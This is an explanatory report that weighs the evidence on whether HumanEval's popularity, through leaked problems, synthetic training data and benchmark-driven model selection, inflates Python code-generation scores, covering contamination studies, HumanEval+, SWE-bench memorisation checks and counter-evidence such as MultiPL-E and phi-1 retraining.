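# Does HumanEval's popularity inflate Python code-generation scores?

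## What HumanEval measures and what an inflated score would be

HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python programming problems. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published it in July 2021 to measure how well large language models write code. A large language model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to continue any text a user gives it, so if it receives the opening lines of a Python function, it writes the rest. HumanEval soon became the usual test of this skill. Siddiq, Dristi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fault in our Stars*, point to a public leaderboard with HumanEval results for more than 120 code-writing models.

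HumanEval's popularity may inflate scores, because a model can do well partly through familiarity with the test. The 164 problems and their solutions are public, so they can end up in the training data for new models, and every developer who wants a good score knows which problems to do well on. People disagree about how much this familiarity raises scores, partly because they have different ideas of what the score measures and what "too high" would mean.

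### The problems and their tests

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues introduced HumanEval together with Codex, a version of OpenAI's GPT model that they had trained further on public code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. They were concerned from the start about contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in training data. Codex's training data came from 54 million public repositories, and GitHub was already full of solutions to known exercises. More than ten repositories, for example, held solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site that had supplied part of another benchmark. A test made from existing exercises would have tested Codex on material it had been trained on.

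"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" introduced HumanEval with 164 problems, all written by hand so that models were less likely to have seen them in training. The paper also notes that handwritten problems aren't guaranteed to be new, since two people can easily think up the same exercise. Codex's training data was collected in May 2020, before the problems were public. Training data collected after HumanEval's release in July 2021 may include the problems themselves.

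Each problem has four parts: a function signature (the line that names the function and its inputs), a description in English, a reference solution and a handful of tests. The model sees the signature and the description, which usually includes an example or two, and must write the body of the function. In one of the easiest problems, the function must return a list with every number increased by one. This takes one line of Python, and the largest Codex model got it right in 90% of its attempts. The model succeeded in 17% of its attempts at adding up the odd numbers at even positions in a list, and in one of 200 attempts at undoing a simple cipher that rotates letters in groups of three.

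The problems are small and self-contained. Chen and colleagues compare some of them to simple software interview questions, and none requires navigating an existing program of thousands of lines. A HumanEval score is therefore evidence of how well a model writes short functions from clear descriptions, but much weaker evidence of how well it does software engineering.

The evaluator runs the model's program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty or malicious code can do no damage, and compares its outputs with the expected ones. Each problem has 7.7 tests on average, and a program counts as correct only if it passes them all. Chen and colleagues preferred testing to comparing the program's text with the reference solution, because there are countless correct ways to write the same function. When they measured textual overlap, correct and incorrect programs often got similar scores.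 Codex solved 28.8% of the problems on its first attempt, while GPT-3, the general-purpose model that came before it, solved none.

### From attempts to a score

Models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The standard metric, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. To estimate it for a problem, the evaluator generates n programs, counts the number c that are correct, and computes

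pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible picks of k programs that contain nothing but failures. The benchmark score is the average over the 164 problems.

Suppose a model writes 10 programs for a problem and 3 are correct. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.30, the share of correct programs. For k = 5, there are 21 ways to pick five of the seven failures and 252 ways to pick five of the ten programs, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Chen and colleagues show that the simpler estimate 1 − (1 − 0.3)^5, which gives 0.83 here, is biased. They generated 200 programs per problem.

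The same ten programs thus score 30% or 92%, depending on k. Most published comparisons use pass@1, and many evaluators switch off the randomness and take one program per problem. Even then, the set-up affects the score. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports that several models wrote otherwise working code with stray characters that Python could not read. The evaluators stripped those characters before running the tests, and the models would have scored lower without this step.

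### How much a gap of a few points means

HumanEval has 164 problems, so each is worth about 0.6 percentage points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposes treating a test's questions as a random draw from a larger, unseen population of similar questions. This is sensible here because the 164 functions are of little interest in themselves. If a model would solve a share p of that population, its score on n questions has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). For p = 0.9 and n = 164, this is √(0.09/164) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 4.6 points to either side.

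The difference between two models' scores is less certain than either score alone, because both scores carry error. If the scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is 3.3 points, so two models near 90% have to be about 6.5 points apart before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. When both models answer the same questions, Miller recommends taking the difference on each question and computing the error from those differences. The same questions tend to be hard for both models, so part of the noise cancels. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of answers, the standard error of the difference falls back to 2.3 points. A lead of one or two points is still very weak evidence of a real difference between two models or two programming languages.

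These formulas are also less reliable for a test this small. *Position* (2025) advises against error bars of this kind for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, and HumanEval has 164. The flaw is clearest for a perfect score, where the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though a model that would solve 98% of such problems in the long run has about a 4% chance of getting all 164 right.

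### Weak tests, a separate source of optimism

A score can also be too high because wrong programs pass the tests, which happens quite often with HumanEval. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a function that should return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted the elements but then converted them to a Python set, which does not preserve order, and it still passed every HumanEval test.

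Their remedy was EvalPlus, a tool that generates more tests. For each problem, ChatGPT first wrote around 30 inputs meant to probe difficult cases. A program then altered these repeatedly (adding one to a number, repeating an item in a list) to get about a thousand more. The correct output for each input came from a reference solution, but 18 of the 164 reference solutions had flaws. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled edge cases such as an empty list, and three were very slow. A missing pair of brackets made one date-checking function reject 31 December 1999. Liu and colleagues rewrote the reference solutions and published the result as HumanEval+, which has the same 164 problems with an average of 764 tests each, up from 9.6 by their count.

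Scores fell for nearly all of the 26 models tested. The table gives pass@1 for some of them, based on one program per problem, generated without random sampling.

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 76.2 | 12.2 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2 | 63.4 | 9.8 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama 34B | 73.2 | 64.6 | 8.6 |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 71.3 | 67.1 | 4.2 |
| StarCoder 15B | 34.1 | 29.3 | 4.8 |

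The fall in scores on HumanEval+ is much firmer evidence than the change in model rankings that Liu and colleagues also stress, because the programs are the same and only the tests have changed. Two open models, WizardCoder and Phind, did no better than ChatGPT on the old tests but overtake it on the new ones. However, WizardCoder leads by only two problems and Phind by six, and each score has a standard error of nearly four points.

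A model that had never seen a HumanEval problem would still get credit for wrong programs that pass the tests, so this error is separate from exposure. HumanEval+ doesn't remove exposure, because it keeps the original problem descriptions.

### What inflation is

Inflation, in the sense that matters here, is the difference between two scores:

inflation = score on HumanEval − score on equally hard problems to which the model had no special exposure

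If a model solves 92% of HumanEval but would solve 84% of unfamiliar problems of the same kind and difficulty, its score is inflated by 8 percentage points. In Miller's terms, the 164 problems are no longer a fair sample of the population, because the model has been exposed to them and not to the others. A standard error cannot reveal this inflation, because it measures variation from random sampling and assumes the sample is fair.

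Researchers can't observe the second score directly, so they have to estimate it. They can write new problems, for instance, but then someone has to judge whether those are as hard as the originals. With 164 new problems and scores near 90%, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 3.3 points, and comparing results question by question can't reduce it because the questions differ. Inflation of less than about 6 points in a single model would therefore be hard to tell from zero.

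The simplest possible cause of an inflated score is training data that contains a HumanEval problem word for word, apart from formatting. A model trained on both the problem and its reference solution may reproduce that solution. Software engineers classify copied code by how closely it matches the original, and Siddiq and colleagues apply this classification to models' answers. A type 1 clone differs from the original only in layout and comments. In a type 2 clone, names and constants may also differ, and a type 3 clone also has whole statements added, removed or changed.

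Semantic duplicates, which are texts that pose or solve the same task in different words or with different code, fall past the end of that scale. A beginner's tutorial on adding one to every item in a list is a semantic duplicate of the easy problem described above, even if its author has never heard of HumanEval. Writing problems by hand does little to prevent such duplicates, because the simpler a task is, the more likely it is that somebody has already explained it online.

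A score can also rise without any test problem in the training data if developers tune to the benchmark, meaning they choose data, training methods or model versions because they raise the score. A mild case appears in the paper that introduced HumanEval. Chen and colleagues suspected that Codex did worse because most code on GitHub looks nothing like a short function with a description above it. They collected about 10,000 problems from contest and interview-practice sites and about 40,000 functions from open-source projects, filtered them, put them in HumanEval's format and trained Codex on them. The new model, Codex-S, solved 37.7% of HumanEval, up from 28.8% for Codex.

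By the definition above, those 9 points were inflation only if they would vanish on new problems of the same kind. Codex-S may well have become better at writing short functions from descriptions in general. In that case its HumanEval score was accurate, and the only mistake would be to treat it as a measure of all programming. Contamination does not necessarily inflate a score either. The list exercise may appear a hundred times in a strong model's training data without raising its score, because the model would have solved the exercise anyway. Finding a benchmark problem in the training data proves exposure, but showing how many points the exposure added takes separate evidence.

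All of these causes differ from a model simply having read a lot of Python. Codex, for example, was trained on 159 gigabytes of it. A model with that background handles lists well because it has seen millions of them, and it will handle them just as well in a new problem. Its score on unfamiliar problems rises along with its HumanEval score, so the difference between the two stays at zero. If a model writes better Python than Go for this reason, the gap between the languages is real. Only the popularity of HumanEval as a test, not the popularity of Python as a language, is a reason to distrust the score.

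### HumanEval in 2026

The top HumanEval scores leave hardly any room for improvement. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested four recent base models, which have had general training but have not yet learned to follow instructions. The models' best HumanEval scores across several prompt wordings were 100.00, 98.78, 88.72 and 76.37%. Qin, Xie and colleagues argue that the two highest scores owe a great deal to leaked test problems, so they are poor evidence of skill. The model with the perfect score got 84.76% on the stricter tests of HumanEval+. Some of that drop could come from recitation, since a model that repeats one of the 18 faulty reference solutions can pass the old tests and fail the new ones.

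Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score close to its ceiling and the differences between them are no larger than chance would produce. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) name HumanEval as an example of rapid saturation. Of the 60 benchmarks they studied, 29 had high or very high saturation. Older benchmarks and those with smaller test sets tended to be more saturated. Much-cited benchmarks were also more saturated, but the link with citations was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for age. This is weak evidence against the idea that popularity by itself saturates a benchmark. It does not settle whether scores are inflated because, as Akhtar and colleagues point out, top models can also bunch together near 100% when they have all truly mastered the task.

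Some researchers no longer test on HumanEval. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *AlgoSkill*, mention it only as something that code models do well on, and test their method on 275 problems from programming contests and interview practice. Others still use it. The May 2026 comparison of Italian and international models reports HumanEval scores with one and with eight attempts, and *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), from September, uses pass@1 on HumanEval+ for its whole experiment.

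HumanEval-X also has versions of the problems in C++, JavaScript and Go, and MultiPL-E extends HumanEval and a similar Python benchmark to 18 languages. Researchers can use these translations to compare a model's Python with its Go or C++ on the same tasks, though the comparison could favour Python if the original problems were in the model's training data.

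## The case that popularity makes the scores too high

Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024), in *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, describe a "conflict between popularity and utility" in coding benchmarks. They work at Cohere, a company that builds language models. In 2023 and 2024, they write, every major announcement of a model with advanced coding skills gave its score on HumanEval, on MBPP (another set of short Python problems) or on both. A high score brought scientific credit and money, and public copies of the tests made it easier to get one. Their argument has four steps:

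1. People copy a benchmark that everyone reports. They put it in their own repositories and in testing tools.
2. Developers gather training data from the same public sites, so the copies end up in it. Models that have learned from the copies then write training data for other models.
3. While they build a model, developers watch its benchmark score and keep whatever raises it.
4. All of this helps the model more on the benchmark's own problems than on other problems of the same kind, so its score rises faster than its ability.

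Matton and colleagues use the word contamination for all of this, including tuning to the benchmark.

### Copies of the problems

Matton and colleagues searched GitHub for the text of each HumanEval prompt. Every prompt appeared at least 43 times, and the median was 99. Many hits were exact copies, which suggests that people had forked the original dataset, copying it whole. Each fork adds a hit for each of the 164 problems, so the counts depend more on how many copies of HumanEval exist than on how many people posted any one problem.

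Producing a single high-quality example of an instruction with matching code by hand can cost dozens of dollars, so developers scrape GitHub and other public sites instead. The GitHub search can't show which copies a particular developer filtered out, but Matton and colleagues doubt that the usual filters catch everything. Most filters look for shared runs of words or for matching hashes, which are short fingerprints of a text. Renaming a variable changes the text but not what the program does. Changing a single word can also turn one task into a different one, as when a function has to recognise verbs instead of decimal numbers.

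Copies of HumanEval can also enter training data through a model's users. People test models by sending them HumanEval prompts, and a company that offers a model online may use a sample of its users' prompts to train the next one. A developer could pick up the benchmark this way even if its scraped data contained no copies. As evidence, Matton and colleagues gave a commercial model the opening words of several HumanEval prompts and published four of the results. One problem asks whether a string is "happy". The opening stopped before the definition, which can't be guessed from the name, but the model correctly added that the string must have at least three letters and that any three in a row must all be different.

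The other examples are less striking. In one, the model left out part of the condition, even though the request identified the text as coming from HumanEval. The happy-string answer is good evidence that the model was trained on that problem, but the problem could have come from a copy on GitHub rather than a user's test. Leakage through users is plausible, but these examples don't establish it.

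Direct leakage is still the best-supported part of the argument. Anyone can count the copies of HumanEval, and two of the four 2026 base models in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* wrote out most of the benchmark from memory, including the reference solutions.

### Training data written by other models

Many developers also train on synthetic data, which is written by another model. In *WizardCoder*, for instance, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2023) started with about 20,000 programming exercises and had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, make them harder, for example by adding a constraint or including faulty code as a distraction. GPT-3.5 also wrote the answers. After repeated rounds they had about 78,000 exercises, which they used to further train the open models StarCoder and CodeLlama.

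Matton and colleagues examined evol-instruct, a popular dataset of this kind with 110,000 prompts. They converted the prompts into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text means, and found the closest match to each HumanEval problem. Most of the matches were very close. For example, HumanEval's x_or_y function returns x if a number is prime and y otherwise. Its closest match is a long-winded C++ exercise with the same function name and the same two worked examples. A search for HumanEval's English description would miss this semantic duplicate.

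The resemblance has two possible explanations, and Matton and colleagues don't choose between them. The number of short, self-contained exercises is limited, and a dataset of this size may cover most of them. Or someone may have given HumanEval problems to the model that wrote the data. For x_or_y, the shared name and numbers almost rule out coincidence. That problem is one of three that Matton and colleagues picked at random from HumanEval, and the closest matches to the other two are also obvious reworkings. If only a third of HumanEval had matches like these, three random picks would all have one about 1 time in 27.

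This kind of leakage can happen without anyone cheating. A developer who has never opened HumanEval can ask a model for exercises and get HumanEval problems back, because the model has learned them. Deleting copies from the scraped data doesn't prevent this, since the duplicates enter later with the synthetic data, reworded and sometimes in a different programming language. Developers can filter the synthetic data too, but according to Matton and colleagues, the StarCoder team removed only exact matches from theirs.

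The Cohere team added evol-instruct to the training data of their model Command R Refresh to see how such data affects scores. The model's HumanEval score rose by 9% and its MBPP score by 2%, while its score on LBPP, their new, harder benchmark, didn't change. WizardCoder's published results also show a larger gain on HumanEval than on MBPP, although Luo and colleagues report that they took steps to prevent leakage. The table gives pass@1 before and after training on the evolved exercises.

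| Models | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder 15B → WizardCoder 15B | 33.6 → 57.3 | 43.6 → 51.8 |
| CodeLlama-Python 34B → WizardCoder 34B | 53.7 → 71.5 | 56.2 → 61.2 |

In both rows the gain on HumanEval is roughly three times the gain on MBPP. If the training had only made the models better at writing short Python functions, the two gains should have been closer. But MBPP problems are often a single sentence, while HumanEval's descriptions are longer and more detailed, like many of the evolved exercises, so some of the extra gain may be real skill at following detailed descriptions. Semantic duplicates of HumanEval fairly clearly got into a widely used dataset, but it is much less clear how many points they added.

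### Choosing models by their HumanEval score

Developers need a way to choose between data filters, training methods and saved versions of a model. HumanEval is quick to run, and its results are widely understood.

Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025) describe working this way in *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*. They built SwallowCode, a large collection of Python code, in stages. To judge a stage, they trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the data with and without it, then kept or dropped the stage based on the model's HumanEval and HumanEval+ scores. They kept a filter for badly styled code that added a little over 1 point and dropped a filter that needed more compute and added less than 1. They also kept two rounds of rewriting by a larger model, which added 7 to 9 and then 5 to 6 points. The model trained on the finished dataset scored 17 points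 higher on HumanEval than one trained on a competing dataset.

These decisions are all sensible, and Fujii and colleagues found no exact copies or close matches of HumanEval's prompts in their data. However, the second round of rewriting turned loose snippets into self-contained, efficient examples, like HumanEval solutions. Fujii and colleagues might have chosen different data if they had used a different benchmark. The larger model may also have learned HumanEval problems, which they checked for with benchmarks published after the model's training cut-off.

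Developers were already using HumanEval scores to guide training decisions in 2023. *SantaCoder* (2023) uses HumanEval and MBPP scores to compare four ways of filtering training data. A blog post, *data leakage in wizard coder* (2023), accuses WizardCoder's developers of testing on HumanEval after every round of new exercises and stopping when the score peaked. The conference version of the WizardCoder paper says they stopped when performance fell on an "external dev set", a separate set of problems for making such decisions. The blog post came out before that version, so it may describe an earlier procedure.

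Choosing which version of a model to release by its HumanEval score can inflate the published score through luck alone. Suppose a developer has ten versions, and each would solve 80% of all problems like HumanEval's. On 164 problems, their scores have a standard error of 3.1 points, so some versions will score higher by luck. If the correlation between any two versions' answers is 0.5, the best of the ten will score about 3.4 points above 80% on average. A developer who publishes that score overstates the version's ability, since the version would average 80% on similar new problems. When the versions differ in ability, the highest scorer also tends to be a better model, so only part of its lead is luck.

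Matton and colleagues call selection for the best HumanEval score "akin to p-hacking", the practice of trying many analyses and reporting the one that gives the desired result. They had no access to developers' decisions, so their evidence that this selection has distorted published scores is indirect and comes from changes in ranking. Mistral Large, for instance, was 2 points ahead of GPT-4o on HumanEval but 13 points behind it on LBPP. The LBPP gap is too large to be due to chance, but leaked copies, synthetic data or LBPP's harder problems could explain it just as well as selection. It is well documented that developers choose by HumanEval score, but the claim that this has made scores too high is an inference.

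Removing copies of the test problems from the training data doesn't prevent selection effects, because developers can still use test scores to choose between versions of a model. They can avoid this by making those choices on other problems. *INFUSER* (2026) presents a training method for reasoning in which the developers saved a version of the model every five training steps and picked the one that did best on 2,000 questions from other benchmarks. They deliberately left HumanEval+ and the paper's other coding benchmark out of that set.

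### Developers act on the argument for newer benchmarks

Leading developers now take the same worry seriously for later tests. SWE-bench, published in 2023, asks a model to fix real bugs in 12 open-source Python projects. The model sees the bug report and the code but not the tests its fix must pass. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, 500 of these problems that software engineers had checked, and developers came to report scores on it routinely when announcing new models.

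OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives contamination as one of two reasons. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task checked for a parameter called edit_only, which the problem description didn't clearly specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that this parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software.

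OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or word-for-word details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini needed only a task's identification number to recite details down to the line numbers of the change. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect how much of it a model has seen. The 31 nearly impossible tasks account for 6.2 of the 100 possible points, but OpenAI doesn't say how many of them GPT-5.2 solved from memory.

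The other reason was faulty tests. OpenAI examined 138 problems that an earlier model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which showed fewer signs of contamination. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. Contamination played no part in that decision, so the fact that a developer abandons a benchmark doesn't prove that its scores were inflated.

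Anthropic kept reporting SWE-bench scores and screened the problems for signs of memorisation. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model and its test results, Anthropic reports that it still found some signs in three versions of SWE-bench, despite trying to remove benchmark material from the training data. A second model compared each fix with the original and estimated the probability that it was memorised, looking for distinctive comments and for identical code where other solutions were possible. A simpler program checked for copied comments. Anthropic then recalculated the scores, excluding every problem that either check had flagged for any model.

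At its main setting, the screen removed 8 to 15% of the problems in each version. Mythos Preview's lead over the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, which was 13.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, shrank by at most 3.5 points on any of the three versions. Anthropic concluded that memorisation doesn't explain the improvement. However, the screen would probably miss a model that had memorised where a bug was and then wrote its own fix. Anthropic's announcement of its next model, *Claude Opus 4.7*, describes the same kind of check in a footnote and reports that that model's lead over Opus 4.6 also holds.

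Some benchmark makers now check for memorised solutions before release. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) screened two of the three parts of *SWE Atlas*, their set of 284 software engineering tasks, and found no clear evidence of memorisation.

### When exposure adds points

The argument assumes that exposure raises scores enough to matter. Exposure helps when passing a test requires something the problem description leaves out, as with edit_only. But HumanEval's descriptions usually contain what a programmer needs, so a capable model has less need to rely on memory.

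Heavy exposure to a test can also have little effect on scores. Anthropic found most of the questions and answers of CharXiv Reasoning, a test of reading scientific charts, in its training data. It then altered 100 questions so that they had different answers but about the same difficulty. Mythos Preview and two competitors' models all scored higher on the altered questions than on the originals, whereas inflation would have made them score lower.

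The inflation from memorised solutions depends on how many problems a model has memorised and how many it could solve anyway. Suppose a model would solve a share q of HumanEval without memorisation and has memorised working solutions to a share m of the problems, easy and hard alike. Its score is then q + m(1 − q), so the inflation is m(1 − q). If it has memorised half the problems, a model that would otherwise solve 40% gains 30 points, while one that would solve 95% gains 2.5. The stronger model would gain more if it had memorised more of the problems it would otherwise get wrong, but at most 5 points.

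## The case that the scores mostly reflect real ability

A model may have trained on every HumanEval problem and still get most of its score from being good at Python. People who defend the scores can accept that copies of the problems are widespread and that filters miss some of them, but they dispute how much this raises scores. Most of the problems are easy enough for a good model to solve without having seen them, a model may forget much of what it saw early in training, and leaked problems account for little of the score of some base models tested in 2026.

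Three studies from 2022 and 2023 tried to estimate what a model would have scored without special exposure to the test. One changed the programming language, one dropped suspicious problems from the test, and one removed material resembling the test problems from the training data.

### The same problems in JavaScript

Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2022), in *MultiPL-E*, translated HumanEval and MBPP from Python into 18 other languages. For each language they wrote a program, typically about 200 lines long, that converts a problem's function signature, description and tests. In the Perl version of one problem, for instance, a Python "dictionary" becomes a "hash" and True becomes 1. The programs don't convert the reference solutions, because the model has to write the function body. The researchers removed three HumanEval problems that came with Python helper functions, which left 161.

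Cassano and colleagues gave these problems to Codex, CodeGen and InCoder, and collected 200 programs per problem in each language. They used a newer version of Codex, which solved 45.9% of the Python problems, compared with 28.8% for the 2021 original. OpenAI had not disclosed the newer version's training data, and they acknowledged that it might include Python solutions to HumanEval.

If Codex had been reciting those solutions, it should have scored noticeably higher in Python than in languages for which nobody had yet published the problems. Instead, it scored 2.3 points higher in JavaScript than in Python, a gap well within chance (p = 0.43). Its results in C++, Scala and TypeScript were also statistically indistinguishable from its Python results. It even passed 40% in Lua, which accounts for 0.2% of activity on GitHub. Cassano and colleagues concluded that any overlap between the training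 data and the test had "a negligible impact".

The tasks are the same in every language, so nobody has to judge whether new problems match the originals in difficulty. But the data are too imprecise to show that the difference between languages is "negligible". With 161 shared problems and scores near 47%, the difference between two languages' scores has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, assuming a correlation of 0.5 to 0.7 between the two sets of results. Cassano and colleagues' results are compatible with a true Python advantage of about 5 points.

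The comparison also assumes that Codex would do equally well in both languages without any exposure, which the MBPP results make doubtful. Codex solved 60.3% of the MBPP problems in Python and did significantly worse in every other language. Perhaps Python was its best language, in which case the tie on HumanEval is even harder to explain if leaked Python solutions gave a large boost. Or perhaps MBPP had leaked and HumanEval hadn't. The gap may also come from the prompts. Cassano and colleagues note that their MBPP prompts contain no worked examples, which Codex needed more in some languages than in others.

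InCoder showed the opposite pattern. It did better in Python than in any other language on HumanEval, but on MBPP it did better in TypeScript, JavaScript and PHP than in Python. Leaked HumanEval solutions would produce this pattern. However, InCoder solved only about 15% of the Python problems on either benchmark, so it can't have memorised many working solutions.

A more serious objection is that a solution learned in Python may carry over to another language. The JavaScript prompt keeps the English description almost word for word and leaves the worked examples in Python's format, so a model that had memorised the Python solution could easily match the prompt to it. It would then only have to rewrite a few lines in a similar language. Codex did carry over some Python habits. In Racket, a niche language, it ended one function with "return", which is a keyword in Python but not in Racket.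 Carrying over one keyword is much less than carrying over a whole memorised solution, but if whole solutions did carry over, the Python and JavaScript scores would both be too high, and comparing them would not reveal the inflation.

Memorised Python solutions would have to carry over almost completely to other languages to hide a large effect, though. Suppose memorisation had raised Codex's Python score from 26% to 46%. To reach 48% in JavaScript, Codex would need to carry over almost all of that gain, or be almost twice as good at JavaScript as at Python without it. Codex also scored about as well in C++ and Scala, which are less like Python. The result is therefore decent evidence against inflation of 15 or 20 points in this model, and weak evidence against inflation of 5.

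Nobody can repeat the comparison cleanly with a current model. Cassano and colleagues put their translations on GitHub in 2022, and HumanEval-X appeared soon afterwards. Translated problems can also reach training data by other routes. The evol-instruct dataset, for example, contains a C++ reworking of x_or_y. If a 2026 model does equally well in Python and JavaScript, that may be because it has seen the problems in both.

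### OpenAI's check on GPT-4

A developer can search its own training data for the test problems and recalculate the score without the ones it finds. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports the result of such a check for HumanEval. OpenAI removed spaces and symbols from the test problems and the training texts, then counted a problem as contaminated if any of three random 50-character pieces of it appeared in a training text.

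The check flagged 25% of HumanEval, or about 41 problems. This was the highest share for any benchmark in the table, compared with 0.6% for MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge. GPT-4 solved 67.0% of all the HumanEval problems and 65.58% of the unflagged ones. OpenAI lists this as a 2.12% drop relative to the original score, which is 1.4 percentage points. These figures are for the base model, not the released version that Liu and colleagues tested.

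The two scores imply that GPT-4 solved about 71% of the flagged problems, 6 points higher than its rate on the others. With only 41 flagged problems, that gap has a standard error of about 8 points. Seeing the flagged problems in training may therefore have added nothing to GPT-4's score on them, or up to 22 points, which would be about 5 points on the whole test. The small fall supports GPT-4's score, but it doesn't rule out a moderate effect even from the copies that OpenAI found.

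The comparison also treats flagged and unflagged problems as equally hard, an assumption that fails elsewhere in the same report. OpenAI flagged 39% of the multiple-choice questions on the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and GPT-4 got 64.1% of those right, compared with 83.6% of the rest. Exposure is unlikely to have made GPT-4 worse, so the flagged questions were probably harder. If the flagged HumanEval problems were also harder than average, their difficulty could have offset a real gain from exposure.

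The larger problem is that the check could miss contamination. It catches any complete exact copy of a problem, because any piece of the copy will match. But it almost always misses a semantic duplicate, and OpenAI acknowledges that even a small difference can cause a miss. The search also covered only the questions, so it would miss a training text that contained a solution without its description. If GPT-4 had seen reworded versions of most of the other 123 problems, both scores would be inflated and the difference between them would still be small. The check therefore gives a loose bound on the effect of exact copies, but not on the effect of other contamination.

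The GPT-4 Technical Report describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance on HumanEval before training had finished, using smaller models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and fitted a curve to each group. The predictions were close, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. OpenAI presents this as a success in forecasting, but it is also some evidence that skill grew steadily, because a sudden jump from memorised solutions would have put GPT-4 above the curves. However, OpenAI trained the smaller models in similar ways. If they had learned from the same copies of the solutions, the curves would already include the inflation.

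### Retraining phi-1 without the look-alikes

The most informative early test changed the training data. Microsoft researchers built phi-1, a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), less than a tenth as many as StarCoder. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that phi-1 still solved 50.6% of HumanEval, against 33.6% for StarCoder, or about 41% when StarCoder got a better prompt.

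Phi-1's training had two stages. The first used Python textbooks written by GPT-3.5 and selected code from the web, and produced a base model that scored 29% on HumanEval. The second used about 880,000 short exercises, also written by GPT-3.5, each with a function description and a solution, in much the same form as HumanEval's problems. That small second stage raised the score by more than 20 points, which made people suspicious of the exercises.

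A conventional search found only four HumanEval descriptions that shared a run of 13 words with any exercise, and on inspection all four were false alarms. Gunasekar and colleagues considered this test too crude, so they also compared the code's embeddings and its syntax trees, which represent a program's structure without names or comments. They then deleted every exercise too similar to a HumanEval problem and repeated the second stage of training on the rest.

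They did this with four definitions of a match. The strictest (95% agreement between syntax trees) removed 42,500 exercises, about 5% of the total. The loosest (80%) removed 354,000, or 40%, including many that only vaguely resembled HumanEval problems. The table gives phi-1's scores before and after retraining, separately for HumanEval problems that had a match among the original exercises and those that had none.

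| Agreement needed for a match | Problems with a match | Score on these | Score on the rest | Score on all 164 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 71 | 81.7 → 74.6 | 26.9 → 32.3 | 50.6 → 50.6 |
| 90% | 93 | 63.4 → 51.6 | 33.8 → 36.6 | 50.6 → 45.1 |
| 85% | 106 | 62.3 → 52.8 | 29.3 → 34.5 | 50.6 → 46.3 |
| 80% | 116 | 59.5 → 52.6 | 29.2 → 27.1 | 50.6 → 45.1 |

Phi-1's overall score fell by at most 5.5 points after retraining, and the model kept about three quarters of its gain from the exercises even with 40% of them removed. Some of the drop may come from having fewer exercises to train on. Even the lowest retrained score is above StarCoder's 41.5% in the same table. Gunasekar and colleagues conclude that contamination, even loosely defined, doesn't explain phi-1's performance.

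However, the rest of the table shows the pattern expected if the look-alikes had helped. At every setting, the retrained model lost 7 to 12 points on the problems that had matches, while its score on the others rose three times and fell slightly once. Phi-1's lead over StarCoder was also confined to the matched problems. At the strictest setting, the original phi-1 beat StarCoder by 24 points on them and trailed it by 2 on the rest. Some of this concentration would occur even if the look-alikes had not helped, since common tasks are easier and more likely to turn up in any set of exercises. StarCoder, which was not trained on these exercises, also did far better on the matched problems (57.7% against 29.0%).

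The experiment did not change the first stage of training. GPT-3.5 also wrote the textbooks, and Gunasekar and colleagues did not search them or the web code for HumanEval problems in the same way, so leaked problems could have contributed to the base model's 29%. The comparison of syntax trees could also miss a duplicate whose solution has a different structure. Deleting similar exercises can't undo tuning to the benchmark, and the remaining exercises still trained phi-1 on short functions with descriptions, the one kind of task HumanEval contains.

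Gunasekar and colleagues also tested phi-1 on 50 new problems in HumanEval's format, written by a team that had no access to the exercises or the finished model. GPT-4 graded the answers, so the scores can be compared between models but not with pass@1. Phi-1 got 52% and StarCoder 51%. The paper says phi-1 scored significantly higher than StarCoder, "as it did on HumanEval", but its lead on HumanEval was 17 points, and a one-point lead on 50 problems means very little. Phi-1 could clearly program, and deleting look-alikes lowered its score by only a few points, but its HumanEval score made it look much better than StarCoder, even though the two were about level on unfamiliar problems.

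### Programming tasks that take hours

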